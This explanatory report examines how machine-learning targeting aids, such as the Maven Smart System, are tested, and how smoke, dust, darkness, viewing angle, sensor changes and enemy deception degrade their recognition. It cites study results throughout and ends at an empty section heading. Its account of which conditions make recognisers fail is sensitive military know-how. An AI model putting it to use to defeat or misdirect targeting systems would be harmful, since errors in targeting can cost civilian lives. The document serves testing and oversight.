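# Edge cases in military AI targeting systems: extreme conditions, spoofing, lost data feeds and the limits of testing

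## What a targeting aid does and how it is tested

A targeting aid is software that detects, identifies, ranks or proposes targets for a human to decide on. Most of the targeting aids that armed forces are now adopting use machine learning, in which a model learns to distinguish a missile launcher from a lorry from examples rather than from rules written by developers. Such a model can do well in tests and still fail in war, because tests sample only some conditions and war brings others, including conditions that an enemy has arranged. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study of AI testing in the US Department of the Air Force (DAF), treats it as certain that models in service will encounter conditions absent from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways. Its example is a model that mislabels an object because its training data contained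 nothing like it. Such a mistake becomes serious when the label informs a decision about what to strike.

The number of such decisions has grown quickly. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that one targeting aid, the Maven Smart System, helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the 2026 campaign against Iran, or about 340 a day (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). This is an official's figure, given at a conference, and it does not separate targets that software proposed from those that people found.

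### From sensor to strike

Suppose a drone flies over a truck carrying a missile launcher at the edge of a wood. The drone's camera produces video, which a computer processes as a series of grids of coloured points. A detection model marks the part of the frame that probably holds an object of interest, usually by drawing a box around it. A classification model then labels the contents of the box, for example as "launcher", "lorry" or "bus", and gives a score for the strength of the match. Many models do both jobs in one pass, but the two can fail separately. Detection can miss the truck, which leaves nothing to classify, or it can work and classification can still label a launcher as a lorry or a lorry as a launcher.

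The next step is fusion, which combines this label with other evidence about the same spot, such as a radar track, an intercepted radio signal, an informant's report or a database entry on what stands at those coordinates. The software, or an analyst working with it, has to judge from position and time whether these items concern the same truck. Agreement between them raises confidence, but it should do so only if the sources are independent. If the database entry came from an earlier drone detection, for example, its agreement with a new drone detection adds little.

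The targeting aid then ranks the truck against other possible targets by importance or urgency, and may suggest how to attack it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, Maven outlines potential targets in yellow and friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue, and its recommender tool proposes a weapons platform and munition for each target.

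Analysts then check the candidate target, military lawyers may advise, and a commander approves the strike, rejects it or asks for more information. US officials emphasize this step. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that humans make the lethal decisions. At the time, the Pentagon was still investigating a US strike that had hit a school at Minab in Iran.

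Each stage in this chain works on the output of the stage before it, so a wrong label is passed on with a box, a score and perhaps a matching database entry. Reviewers mostly see what the software has flagged. They can reject a false alarm if they have the time and information to recognise it, but they may never see a launcher that the detector missed or a group of civilians that it failed to mark.

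### Image recognisers, fusion platforms and language-model agents

The term "AI targeting" covers at least three kinds of software, which need different tests.

An image recogniser handles detection and classification, taking in pictures or video and producing boxes, labels and scores. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that gave the present system its name, began in 2017 as an effort to label drone imagery, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters wire story. A tester can measure a recogniser fairly directly by showing it pictures whose contents are known and counting the mistakes.

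A data-fusion platform combines many sources on one screen and lets staff take possible targets from detection to decision. The main American example is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. According to Newsmax, its inputs include satellites, drones, radars, other sensors and intelligence reports, and it identifies things such as enemy vehicles, buildings and weapons stockpiles. Lyngaas recounts a demonstration in which Stanley said staff had previously done this work across eight or nine systems and moved detections between them by hand. In March 2026 the Pentagon ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a settled place in the defence budget. A Pentagon official quoted by Harper said it had more than 100,000 users by September, up from about 50,000 in January.

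A platform like this contains image recognisers, but it can fail even if each one scores well. It can match a detection to the wrong track, place it at the wrong coordinates, or pair it with an outdated record, and no set of labelled pictures would expose those faults.

Language-model agents are the newest addition. A language model generates text using patterns learned from a very large body of text. An agent is a language model with permission to search databases and run other software over several steps. An officer might ask which launchers could reach a given base tonight, and the agent would query the track database, go through recent reports and write up options. Lyngaas, citing several people familiar with US operations, reports that tools such as Anthropic's language model Claude have sifted data and flagged potential targets in the Iran war.

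The Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, wants to go further. Its AI strategy (2026) sets up a project named Agent Network to develop agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". (The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it.) The department's launch announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. It also states that Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously. The announcement does not identify the models, but it refers to "frontier AI companies", which suggests large language models like Claude.

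An agent makes different kinds of mistakes. It can leave a doubt out of a summary, query the wrong source, or produce a fluent statement that none of its sources supports. It also depends on the systems that supply its information, so if it retrieves a wrong label from a fusion platform, it will base its options on that label.

### How a classifier learns

The classifier is the best understood of these components, and most of the vocabulary of AI testing comes from it. Developers start with a large set of pictures in which people have marked and named the objects. The model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. For each picture, it computes a score for every possible label. A formula known as the objective function measures how good the model's answers are, and a learning algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to improve that measure. After many rounds,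 the model labels most of the training pictures correctly.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) points out that computer-vision models may have hundreds of millions of parameters, with no straightforward interpretation. So a tester cannot inspect the model to find its rule for "launcher", and there may be no rule that a person would recognise. The model has learned patterns in the training pictures that go along with the label. These may include the shape of the launch tubes, but also the colour of the soil, if most of the launchers in the training pictures stood on sand.

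Testers must therefore judge the model by its behaviour, and the test data limit how reliable that judgement can be. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled systems, distinguishes four data sets.

- The training set is the material from which the model learns. A high score on it proves little, because a model with enough parameters can come close to memorising its examples. The manual rules it out as a measure of operational performance.
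- The validation set comes from the same population as the training set. Developers use it while the work is going on, to see how learning progresses and to choose settings such as the size of the model or the speed of adjustment.
- The test set serves to assess the model once learning is complete. Developers and testers share it, and it may again come from the same population.
- The independent test set has no example in common with the other three, and the testers keep it from the developers. It should represent real operations, leave room for erroneous inputs, and include out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the data on which the model was trained.

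An independent test set is useful even when the developers have held back pictures that were not used in training, because those pictures may come from the same source as the training data. Developers commonly set aside 10 to 30 percent of their data for testing, according to the Department of Defense's guidebook. If all the data came from drone flights over one desert in one summer, a high score on the held-back pictures mainly shows that the model works in those conditions. In addition, a team that checks successive versions of its model against the same test set will tend to keep the changes that raise the score, so over time the score becomes a less reliable measure of how the model handles new pictures. An independent test set guards against this second problem as long as the developers do not see it, but it guards against the first only if someone has collected data under different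 conditions.

### Precision and recall

Accuracy, the share of a classifier's answers that are right, is a misleading measure for targeting because most objects on a battlefield are not targets.

Take an area with 1,040 objects, of which 40 are missile launchers and 1,000 are something else. A model finds 90 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 4 percent of the other objects. Both figures sound respectable. In numbers of objects, the results are:

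| | Model flags it | Model does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Launcher (40) | 36 true positives | 4 false negatives |
| Other object (1,000) | 40 false positives | 960 true negatives |

Recall is the share of real launchers that the model finds, here 36 of 40, or 90 percent. Precision is the share of flagged objects that really are launchers, here 36 of 76, or 47 percent. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, here 996 of 1,040, or just under 96 percent. A model that never flagged anything would be useless, but its accuracy would be slightly higher, with 1,000 right answers out of 1,040.

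Precision also depends on how common the targets are. In a district with 10 launchers among 1,010 objects, the same model finds 9 launchers and still raises 40 false alarms, so its precision drops to 18 percent. Testing the model on a range with many launchers will therefore overstate its precision in a real area that has few.

Developers can trade precision against recall. Requiring a higher score before the model raises a flag reduces false alarms but increases misses, and requiring a lower score does the reverse. The right balance is a military and moral question more than a technical one. The Department of Defense's guidebook warns that common formulas that combine precision and recall into a single number treat the two as equally important, which they rarely are in a real mission. Neither measure accounts for the kinds of objects involved in the errors, so forty false alarms over derelict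 trailers give the same precision as forty over school buses.

### Developmental and operational testing

Scores like these describe a model, not the whole targeting aid. To judge whether the aid is fit for use, the US military does two kinds of testing. Developmental testing is done during design and engineering to find faults and check the system against its specification. Operational testing puts the system in the hands of typical users, under conditions as close as possible to combat, to see whether they can accomplish the mission with it. For the launcher model, a developmental test might measure recall on video from the specified camera at the specified height. An operational test might give the whole targeting aid to an ordinary targeting cell during an exercise, with camouflage, radio trouble and a commander pressing for answers, and then check how many of the targets the cell put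 forward were real.

Developmental testing is the job of the people responsible for building and buying the system: the contractor, the programme office and government test teams. The Air Force Test Center does much of this work for the Air Force, and its 96th Test Wing in Florida handles command-and-control and intelligence systems, according to the National Academies. Each service has its own independent agency for operational testing, according to AcqNotes' *Department of Defense Test Organizations*. The Navy's is the Operational Test and Evaluation Force in Norfolk. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who sits above these agencies, sets policy, analyses the results for major programmes and gives independent assessments to the Secretary of Defense and Congress, though with a smaller staff since cuts in 2025, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Operational testing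 is kept separate so that the people who declare a system ready are not those whose programme suffers if it isn't.

Aircraft traditionally went through the two kinds of testing one after the other. They entered service if they passed the operational test and went back to the engineers if they failed. The National Academies committee concluded that this arrangement, which had worked well for most Air Force weapons over some 70 years, fails for AI. An aircraft design stays much the same for years after its tests, but developers retrain a model whenever conditions change, which in effect produces a new model whose parameters nobody has yet tested in the field.

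The written procedures do not yet cover every kind of targeting aid either. The Department of Defense's manual deals mainly with supervised learning, or learning from labelled examples, and explicitly excludes generative AI, which includes language models, until test procedures for it mature. The guidebook also leaves most of its coverage of generative AI to later editions. The two documents therefore provide AI-specific test procedures for an image recogniser inside a fusion platform, but little for the language-model agent that uses the recogniser's output to draft a commander's options. The Department of War does promise, however, that Agent Network will undergo rigorous testing and operational evaluation.

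## What counts as an edge case in a learned system

An edge case is a situation at or beyond the limits of what developers built and tested a system for, so its usual performance may not hold there. The same scene can be an edge case for one model and routine for another if they learned from different data.

Much of the writing on edge cases concerns self-driving cars, which also depend on learned image recognisers. Even in that field, a unified definition is hard to find, according to *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024), a survey of methods for finding such cases. Engineers use the term for a single condition at its limit, an unusual combination of ordinary conditions, an input unlike the training data, and a rare event with serious consequences. A scene can fit only one of these descriptions, and a test designed for one can miss the others.

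### Four meanings of the term

Philip Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, writes in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (2026) that an edge case was historically an extreme value or a boundary condition. Very low visibility is an example from the road. For the launcher model, an example might be a drone flying at the greatest height in its specification. If the developers collected thousands of training pictures from that height, the model may do well there. The condition would then be extreme, but neither unfamiliar to the model nor especially dangerous.

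A corner case is an unusual combination of conditions that are each ordinary. Rahmani and colleagues give the example of moderate rain, a curved road, dense traffic and sudden braking. For the launcher model, the combination might be a low sun, thin haze, a steep camera angle and netting over half the vehicle. A tester who varies one condition at a time could miss a failure that occurs only when the conditions combine. If the developers foresaw this combination and staged it for the training set, it would still be a corner case, even though the model had been trained on it.

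The way objects are combined sometimes changes what a scene means. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares a pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole. Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a sign, but a car at the worker's sign must wait until the worker turns it round. Similarly, several men around a lorry loaded with long tubes could be a launch crew or could be delivering drainage pipes.

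"Corner case" also has several meanings. Koopman mentions one in which two or more values are at their extremes together, while *A-Eye* (2022), a paper on generating corner cases for driving, extends the term to almost anything missing from the training data. The narrower meaning of a combination of ordinary conditions is more useful to testers because it identifies a particular gap in the tests.

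Koopman illustrates out-of-distribution inputs, those unlike the training data, with a car trained on data from dry days and wet days. A damp road after the rain has stopped lies between the two groups, and the model could arbitrarily treat it as fully dry or fully wet. A frozen road lies far outside both, and the data give no basis for a response. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) instead distinguishes a new object in an otherwise familiar picture from familiar objects in a picture whose whole appearance has changed. An unfamiliar make of truck on the usual sand would be an example of the first, and a known launcher photographed in snow would be an example of the second.

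Inputs like these need not be rare. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones. A targeting aid would have the same problem with a type of water tanker that supplies every village in a district but is missing from the aid's training set. This could happen with the tanker in plain view at noon, without any extreme conditions.

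The remaining meaning of "edge case" concerns consequences. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations, gives the example of a passenger jet landing on a highway. This is very unlikely, but people still expect a self-driving car to avoid the collision. Suppose that a launcher is standing in a hospital courtyard, in good light, and the recogniser labels it correctly. This is not an edge case for the recogniser, but it may be one for the targeting aid as a whole if the ranking software treats this launcher like any other.

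### The operating envelope and the scenarios inside it

Someone has to state a system's limits before anyone can decide whether a scene lies beyond them. The operating envelope is the stated set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, including place, weather, sensors, enemy behaviour and data supply. Car engineers call this the operational design domain. For the launcher model, the envelope might be daylight video from one type of camera, at 2,000 to 4,000 metres, over open desert, with visibility above five kilometres and a working satellite position. Kapusta and colleagues define assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence in a system "while operating within its defined scope". Test results are not evidence that the system will work or fail outside that scope.

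A scene inside the envelope can still be an edge case, because the envelope is described in words while the model learned from particular pictures. "Open desert" includes salt flats, rubbish tips and herders' camps that may be missing from those pictures. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists the same difficulty among its challenges: requirements are often too broad or too narrow, and opaque AI components perform in unknown ways in untested scenarios. The guidebook does not formally apply to most targeting aids, because it excludes decision aids that do not physically act, but these aids have the same problem. An envelope of "all weather, worldwide" includes conditions in which nobody has tested the system. One that covers only clear desert daylight may be accurate but exclude most of the days on which a commander wants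 to use the system.

The road-vehicle industry has a more developed way of sorting scenarios. ISO 21448, published by the International Organization for Standardization, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system's specification or performance is inadequate for the situation, as when a recogniser on a working computer mistakes a lorry for a launcher. A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a failed circuit. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) set out the four areas of ISO 21448 in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*. The examples in the table apply them to the launcher model.

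| | System behaves safely | System behaves hazardously |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the engineers | Area 1: launchers on clear sand, which tests have covered | Area 2: smoke, in which tests have shown many errors |
| Unknown to the engineers | Area 4: a new type of tent, which the model would correctly ignore | Area 3: a new type of water tanker, which the model would label a launcher |

To reduce the risk in areas 2 and 3, engineers look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that expose a weakness in the system. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes this process in a simulator. A generated layout makes the navigation software violate its safety limits, which reveals a scenario in area 3. The scenario moves to area 2 because the engineers now know about it, and then to area 1 once they have reduced its risk to an acceptable level.

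Retraining is only one way to do this. The measures in ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) include restricting what the system does and handing authority to a person. If the launcher model fails in smoke, its owners could collect smoky pictures and retrain it, or exclude smoke from the envelope and give those scenes to an analyst. The standard also has a separate clause on the risk that remains from scenarios engineers have not discovered.

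The analogy with driving fails when an enemy is present. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate a system's intended use. That is reasonable for a family car, because other drivers seldom arrange a scene to make the car misread it, but deception is routine in war. *Corner cases in machine learning processes* (Heidecker, Bieshaar and Sick, 2024) allows that a deliberate attack on a model might not count as a classic corner case. Kapusta and colleagues, writing for the military, include adversarial conditions among the edge cases that validation must cover, which is the better usage for a targeting aid.

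An enemy also complicates the division into known and unknown edge cases, because an enemy who has watched which vehicles survive may already know of a weakness that the testers have not found. Fixes may not last either. Damp roads do not adapt once engineers have trained a self-driving car to handle them, but an enemy whose smoke no longer works can try nets or decoys. Missed targets are also harder to detect than car crashes, because a launcher that the model missed may leave no evidence until it fires.

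### Frequency, error rate and harm

The four meanings do not show which edge cases deserve attention first. For that, an engineer needs an estimate of risk. Kapusta and colleagues take their definition from a US military safety standard, in which risk combines the severity of a mishap with its probability. For a class of situations, the probability has two parts: how often the class occurs and how often the system gets it wrong. This gives

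$$\text{risk} = \text{frequency in use} \times \text{error rate} \times \text{harm per error}$$

and the risk of the whole system is the sum over all classes of situation,

$$R = \sum_k f_k\, e_k\, h_k$$

where $f_k$ is the share of scenes that belong to class $k$, $e_k$ is the error rate in that class, and $h_k$ is the average harm of one error.

Suppose a model classifies 10,000 scenes. In 1,000 of them a lorry stands in haze, and the model gets 5 percent, or 50, wrong. Each error wastes some of an analyst's time and counts as one unit of harm. Another 10 scenes show a school bus, and the model labels 20 percent, or 2, of the buses as launchers. If each of these errors counts as 1,000 units because it could contribute to a strike on children, the buses account for 2,000 units and the lorries for 50, so the rarer class carries forty times the risk. The figure of 1,000, however, is a moral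 judgement that testing cannot determine.

Heidecker and colleagues use a similar weighting, multiplying the model's loss on an input by a weight for the input's relevance to the task, so that a pedestrian directly in front of a car counts for more than one far away. They call an input a corner case if this weighted loss, averaged over the possible correct answers, exceeds a chosen threshold even for the best possible prediction. How often an input occurs affects the total risk in their scheme, but not whether the input is a corner case.

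Many tiny risks can add up to a large one. Koopman (2018) imagines 100,000 kinds of unsafe surprise, each of which happens once in 100 billion miles. Together they produce one surprise every million miles, but a billion miles of testing would reveal only about 1 percent of the kinds. With this pattern, which he calls a heavy tail, fixing any one kind of surprise makes almost no difference to the total risk.

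Frequency is the term that war changes most. Suppose that the launcher model is right on 99 percent of clear images and 40 percent of smoke-covered ones. If 1 percent of the test images are smoky, its accuracy is

$$0.99 \times 0.99 + 0.01 \times 0.40 = 0.984$$

or 98.4 percent. If the enemy then makes half of all scenes smoky, its accuracy becomes

$$0.50 \times 0.99 + 0.50 \times 0.40 = 0.695$$

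or 69.5 percent. In 1,000 images, the errors rise from about 16 to 305, and nearly all the additional errors come from smoke. The model itself has not changed.

The score of 98.4 percent was correct for its test set, but it depended on the mix of conditions in that set as much as on the model. The separate figures for clear and smoky images are more useful because a planner can use them to calculate the overall score for any share of smoke. But a test of 1,000 images with 1 percent smoke includes only 10 smoky ones, too few to measure the error rate in smoke well. Smoke from burning oil may also look different from grenade smoke on a test range.

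In war, the frequency of an edge case is partly the enemy's choice, and an enemy has the most reason to produce the conditions in which the error rate is highest. Rain on the road, by contrast, does not become more common because a car handles it badly. The enemy's control is limited, since smoke costs money, disperses in wind and can blind the side that makes it. The attacker's own bombs also raise smoke and dust, so the conditions would change even against an enemy who knew nothing about the model. The frequency of smoke in old footage is therefore a poor guide for testers. They would be safer asking which conditions an enemy could create cheaply, and then examining the error rate and harm in each.

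### Why a classifier can be confident about an unfamiliar input

These errors would matter less if the model reliably gave low scores to unfamiliar scenes, since software could then send those scenes to an analyst. An ordinary classifier does not do this reliably because it divides 100 percent among a fixed list of labels, whatever the picture contains.

It usually does this by converting the raw score $z_i$ for each label into a share $p_i$ with a formula known as softmax:

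$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a model gives a picture raw scores of 4 for "launcher", 1 for "lorry" and 0 for "bus". The formula gives "launcher" about 94 percent. This number compares "launcher" with the other two labels and does not measure how closely the picture resembles the training data. If the object is a water tanker, which is not on the list of labels, its long cylinder may favour "launcher" over "lorry" and "bus", and the model will report a high percentage.

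Moving further from the training data can even raise the score. During training, the model learns boundaries between the labels, and in a simple model the raw scores grow with distance from a boundary. Doubling the raw scores in the example to 8, 2 and 0 raises the share for "launcher" from 94 to 99.7 percent. So an input far from all the training pictures can score higher than a typical launcher if it lies on the "launcher" side of the boundary. Large networks follow this pattern less consistently, but ordinary training on labelled pictures does not force confidence to fall as inputs become stranger.

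Koopman says machine learning tends to be over-confident on edge cases, though he offers no measurements. Heidecker and colleagues illustrate a related problem with an artificial two-class example. The expected loss was high for many samples close to the class boundary, most of which were not corner cases, and low for some samples further away, including the ones that could matter. An engineer who searched only for inputs on which the model appeared uncertain would have missed those and collected mostly samples that were not corner cases.

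Several remedies partly help. Developers can calibrate a model by adjusting its scores so that labels with a score of 90 percent are right about 90 percent of the time. This adjustment holds only for data similar to the data used to make it. They can also add a label for "other", but the model learns only about the other objects they include. A third option is to add a detector that compares each input with the training data and flags unfamiliar ones. Koopman says that making a robotaxi recognise when it needs help is "far from a solved problem".

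A system can also request help and still fail. Koopman recounts that in Austin in January 2026, a robotaxi sent a remote assistant a query about whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the robotaxi drove past the stopped bus.

### When "edge case" is an excuse

Critics who regard "edge case" as cover for poor design have also made school buses their standard example. Tech Brew (2026) reports that many robotaxi failures, including those of Waymo's vehicles around school buses, are not edge cases because the situations are fairly common. Koopman instead applies the term to anything that the training data under-represent, however common it is on the street. By his definition, a self-driving car that makes a mistake without an equipment defect has met an edge case. But he also complains that companies use the term to deflect embarrassing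 news, and he treats whether they should have dealt with the problem earlier as a separate question.

Under Koopman's definition, calling a mistake an edge case cannot excuse it, since the label would apply to every mistake the software makes. The label means only that the cause lies in the training. Responsibility depends on what the developers could have foreseen and what they promised.

The objection therefore holds when the failure occurred in conditions that the stated envelope included, or that anyone could have expected where the system would be used. Smoke, dust, camouflage nets, burnt-out vehicles and civilian buses are all normal in war, and a developer who left them out of the tests cannot excuse the omission by saying they were rare in the data. The objection holds even more strongly after a first failure, because the scenario is then known. Retraining may not fix the failure,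 as Koopman notes of attempts to teach robotaxis about school buses, but the owner can still restrict the system's use.

The objection is weaker against a device the enemy has just invented. The Department of Defense guidebook on AI testing says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. A single failure on a new kind of scene therefore does not prove that the developers were careless. They are also not mainly to blame if a commander knowingly uses the aid outside a clearly stated operating envelope. A vendor could abuse that defence by defining the envelope so narrowly that every real mission falls outside it, so the buyer has good reason to settle the envelope before testing begins.

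## How extreme operating conditions degrade recognition

The smoke in the earlier example cut a model's accuracy from 99 to 40 percent by changing the image's pixel values. Other conditions change those values in different ways. Distance leaves fewer pixels on the target, a steeper view shows different surfaces, and a new sensor records a different physical quantity. Fixing the errors caused by smoke may therefore do nothing to reduce those caused by a change in viewing angle.

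### Smoke, dust, snow and darkness

Smoke and dust block part of the light from the scene and scatter other light into the camera, which adds a grey or brown veil. A standard formula for this is

$$I = J\,t + A\,(1 - t)$$

where $J$ is the brightness of a point in clear air, $t$ is the share of its light that reaches the camera, $A$ is the brightness of the veil and $I$ is what the camera records. Suppose that a launcher has a brightness of 0.7 and the sand behind it 0.5, a difference of 0.2. If the smoke lets a quarter of the light through, the difference shrinks to 0.05, however bright the veil is. The launcher's outline may then be hard to separate from the camera's own noise.

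In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) used this formula to add smoke and dust to aerial photographs, and similar models to add rain, glare, camera shake and low light. They were testing software that finds missing people from drones and, like a targeting aid, has to pick out small objects in large frames. They trained three detectors of different designs on clear pictures. They also set each detector's score threshold on clear pictures, because an operator has to choose a threshold before the flight. The table gives recall at the strongest setting of each condition, on a test set of 862 images containing 1,097 people.

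| Condition | Recall across the three detectors |
|---|---|
| Clear | 88–89% |
| Rain | 78–86% |
| Sun glare on water | 63–67% |
| Camera shake | 33–48% |
| Smoke | 30–39% |
| Dust | 5–16% |
| Low light | 0% |

Smoke and dust reduced overall contrast by almost the same amount, but dust hid many more people, so a tester cannot predict recall from contrast alone. Glare raised one detector's false alarms from 33 to 655. Recall does not count false alarms, but an analyst would have to look at each one.

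In low light, the camera collects fewer photons and random noise makes up more of the picture. Vinaykumar and Kamasani's strongest darkening setting kept about 4.5 percent of the light, which they compare to dim dusk rather than full night. They also tested one detector on 300 real night photographs taken by drones, and it found 2 of the 759 people in them. The photographs showed city scenes, but the detector had been trained on pictures of countryside, so darkness may not explain the whole failure.

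The two-author study from Flower Mound High School applied one condition at a time and did not match the strength of each to real fires or storms. Its table is therefore good evidence that recall depends heavily on the condition, but weak evidence of how well a detector would perform in a particular fire.

Snow can change an object's appearance as well as reduce visibility. *Teaching in adverse scenes* (2025) shows a real drone scene with snow and fog in which every detector tested missed the buses, because the snow on them made them look unlike the buses in the training data. In another scene, dense fog blurred objects so much that the detectors mistook parts of the background for targets.

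### Viewing angle and distance

The best-known military example involves a change of viewpoint. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that in December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence official in the US Air Force, described a test of an experimental target recogniser. The recogniser at first worked with a sensor that viewed the ground at an angle and searched for one surface-to-surface missile. When it then received data from a different sensor, which searched for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25 percent of the time.

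The 90 percent in the headline was the program's own confidence on that test, not an accuracy measured earlier. A classifier's score does not measure how familiar a picture is. Simpson called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. Military Times retold the case in 2026 as a result from "real conditions", but Defense One described a test.

This is a general's spoken summary from nearly five years ago, and it leaves out the number of images and the model's design. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the case cannot show how much of the loss came from the angle.

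Later radar work has separated these causes. Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes from successive positions of a moving aircraft into a picture of the ground, and it works at night and in any weather. For *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded 40 types of civilian vehicle from the air at four depression angles (how far below the horizontal the radar points). When the training and test images came from the same mix of conditions, the best of ten models identified 96 percent of the vehicles correctly. When the training images all came from 15 degrees, the most accurate model in that test scored 63 percent at 30 degrees, 45 percent at 45 degrees and 21 percent at 60 degrees.

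Shaya (2026) used the same images in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* but gave every model the same amount of training data, 230 images per vehicle type. He trained models on every combination of angles that left out at least one, then tested them on the missing angles. Average accuracy was 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees. Models trained at a single angle scored 83 to 89 percent on held-back images from that angle. Random guessing would score 2.5 percent.

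A model that Shaya trained on images taken at a viewing angle of 15 degrees and tested at 60 degrees scored 22 percent. This is close to Simpson's 25 percent only by coincidence, since the tasks and sensors differed. Each of Shaya's images held one vehicle and the radar stayed the same, so a change of viewpoint alone can cause a loss this large, at least in radar.

Recognition suffers because a radar picture consists largely of strong echoes from corners, edges and flat plates. According to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of the field, even small changes of angle can alter which of these echoes dominate. The direction the vehicle faces also matters. When Liu and colleagues trained models on vehicles seen within a 60-degree range of directions and tested them on the other 300 degrees, the best model reached only 29 percent.

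Distance reduces the number of pixels a target covers. With the same lens, a truck that covers 60 by 20 pixels from a height of 2,000 metres covers 30 by 10 from 4,000 metres, a quarter as many pixels. Both heights were inside the launcher model's operating envelope in the earlier example. At the greater height, the gaps between the launch tubes may be narrower than one pixel, which would make the tubes look like a single tank.

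### A different sensor, or a partly hidden target

A camera records reflected light, while a thermal infrared sensor records mainly heat. A launcher that has just been driving shows a bright engine in infrared, but one that has stood all night may be about as warm as the ground. The same vehicle can therefore produce two different patterns, and a model trained on one may not recognise the other.

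Smaller sensor changes degrade recognition less. Liu and colleagues trained models on one radar frequency band and tested them on another, and the best model still scored 89 percent. When the polarization (the direction in which the radar waves vibrate) changed, the best score was 85 percent. For these vehicles, a new angle lowered scores much more than a new radar setting did.

Partly hidden vehicles were harder to recognize. Liu and colleagues trained ten models on scenes of sandstone and bare soil, then tested them in a city, a factory area and woodland, where trees and buildings blocked some echoes and added others. The best model scored 34 percent overall, and seven of the ten models scored below 7 percent in woodland.

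Hidden vehicles account for only part of this loss, because the models had also learned the background. When Shaya blanked out the vehicle in every training and test picture, a model still classified 63 percent of the vehicles correctly in familiar scenes. In new scenes, the background reduced accuracy, which was 23 percent with the whole picture and 31 percent with only a square around the vehicle. Removing most of the background therefore recovered only a small part of the loss. The rest cannot all be attributed to trees and buildings blocking the view, because the square still contained some of the surroundings.

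Damage also changes a vehicle's shape. A launcher with a bent tube may lose the feature the model depends on, and a burnt-out launcher may keep that feature although it no longer threatens anyone. None of the seven test settings in *ATRNet-STAR* varies damage, so its scores give little indication of how well a model would perform on a battlefield with many wrecks.

### Vibration, wear, small computers and crowded scenes

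Vibration smears each point of a picture into a short line, and the harm depends on the line's length relative to the target. In the test set behind the table above, the strongest camera shake made lines 16 pixels long. Vinaykumar and Kamasani also tested a second set of larger photographs, where the lines were 100 pixels long and the three detectors found almost nobody. Most people in both sets were roughly 30 to 100 pixels in size. A vendor's figure for "performance under vibration" therefore means little without the target's size in pixels.

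Heat adds electronic noise in many sensors and makes the air shimmer over hot ground. Sand can scratch a lens, and individual pixels can fail over time. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) lists sensor noise and faulty equipment among the things that corrupt data in the field. All sensing systems face these problems, but the study adds that theory does not explain well how they affect many AI models, and that such models often fail in brittle and unintuitive ways. Testing a model with a new camera would not show how it performs with one that has spent a year in a desert.

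A drone also has less computing power than a laboratory. To fit a model onto it, engineers can store each parameter with fewer digits or remove parameters that seem to have little effect. A model with 100 million parameters takes 400 megabytes at 32 bits each and 100 megabytes at 8 bits. The rounding shifts the model's raw scores slightly, which can change the label when two scores are close. A 4 to 1 lead for "launcher" over "lorry" would survive, but a lead of 2.1 to 2.0, as might occur in haze, could be reversed. Compression could therefore cause most of its errors on difficult pictures while barely changing average accuracy on clear ones. Testers can detect this only by running their tests on the compressed version that will fly.

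Shrinking the picture also saves computation, but it leaves fewer pixels for each object. The larger photographs in *AegisBench* are 4,000 pixels wide. If a drone's computer reduced one to 1,000 pixels wide, a person 40 pixels tall would become 10 pixels tall. Vinaykumar and Kamasani avoided this by cutting each photograph into 20 overlapping tiles, which means running the detector 20 times per photograph.

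Crowded scenes also make recognition harder. Many detectors return no more than a fixed number of boxes, and most merge boxes that overlap heavily, so two launchers parked close together can be reported as one. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) tested detectors that search for any object a user names. Their scores held up on pictures with a moderate number of objects but fell sharply on crowded satellite pictures. The crowded pictures also had objects of very different sizes and finer distinctions between types, so crowding was only one possible cause of the drop.

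### Collecting and simulating more training data

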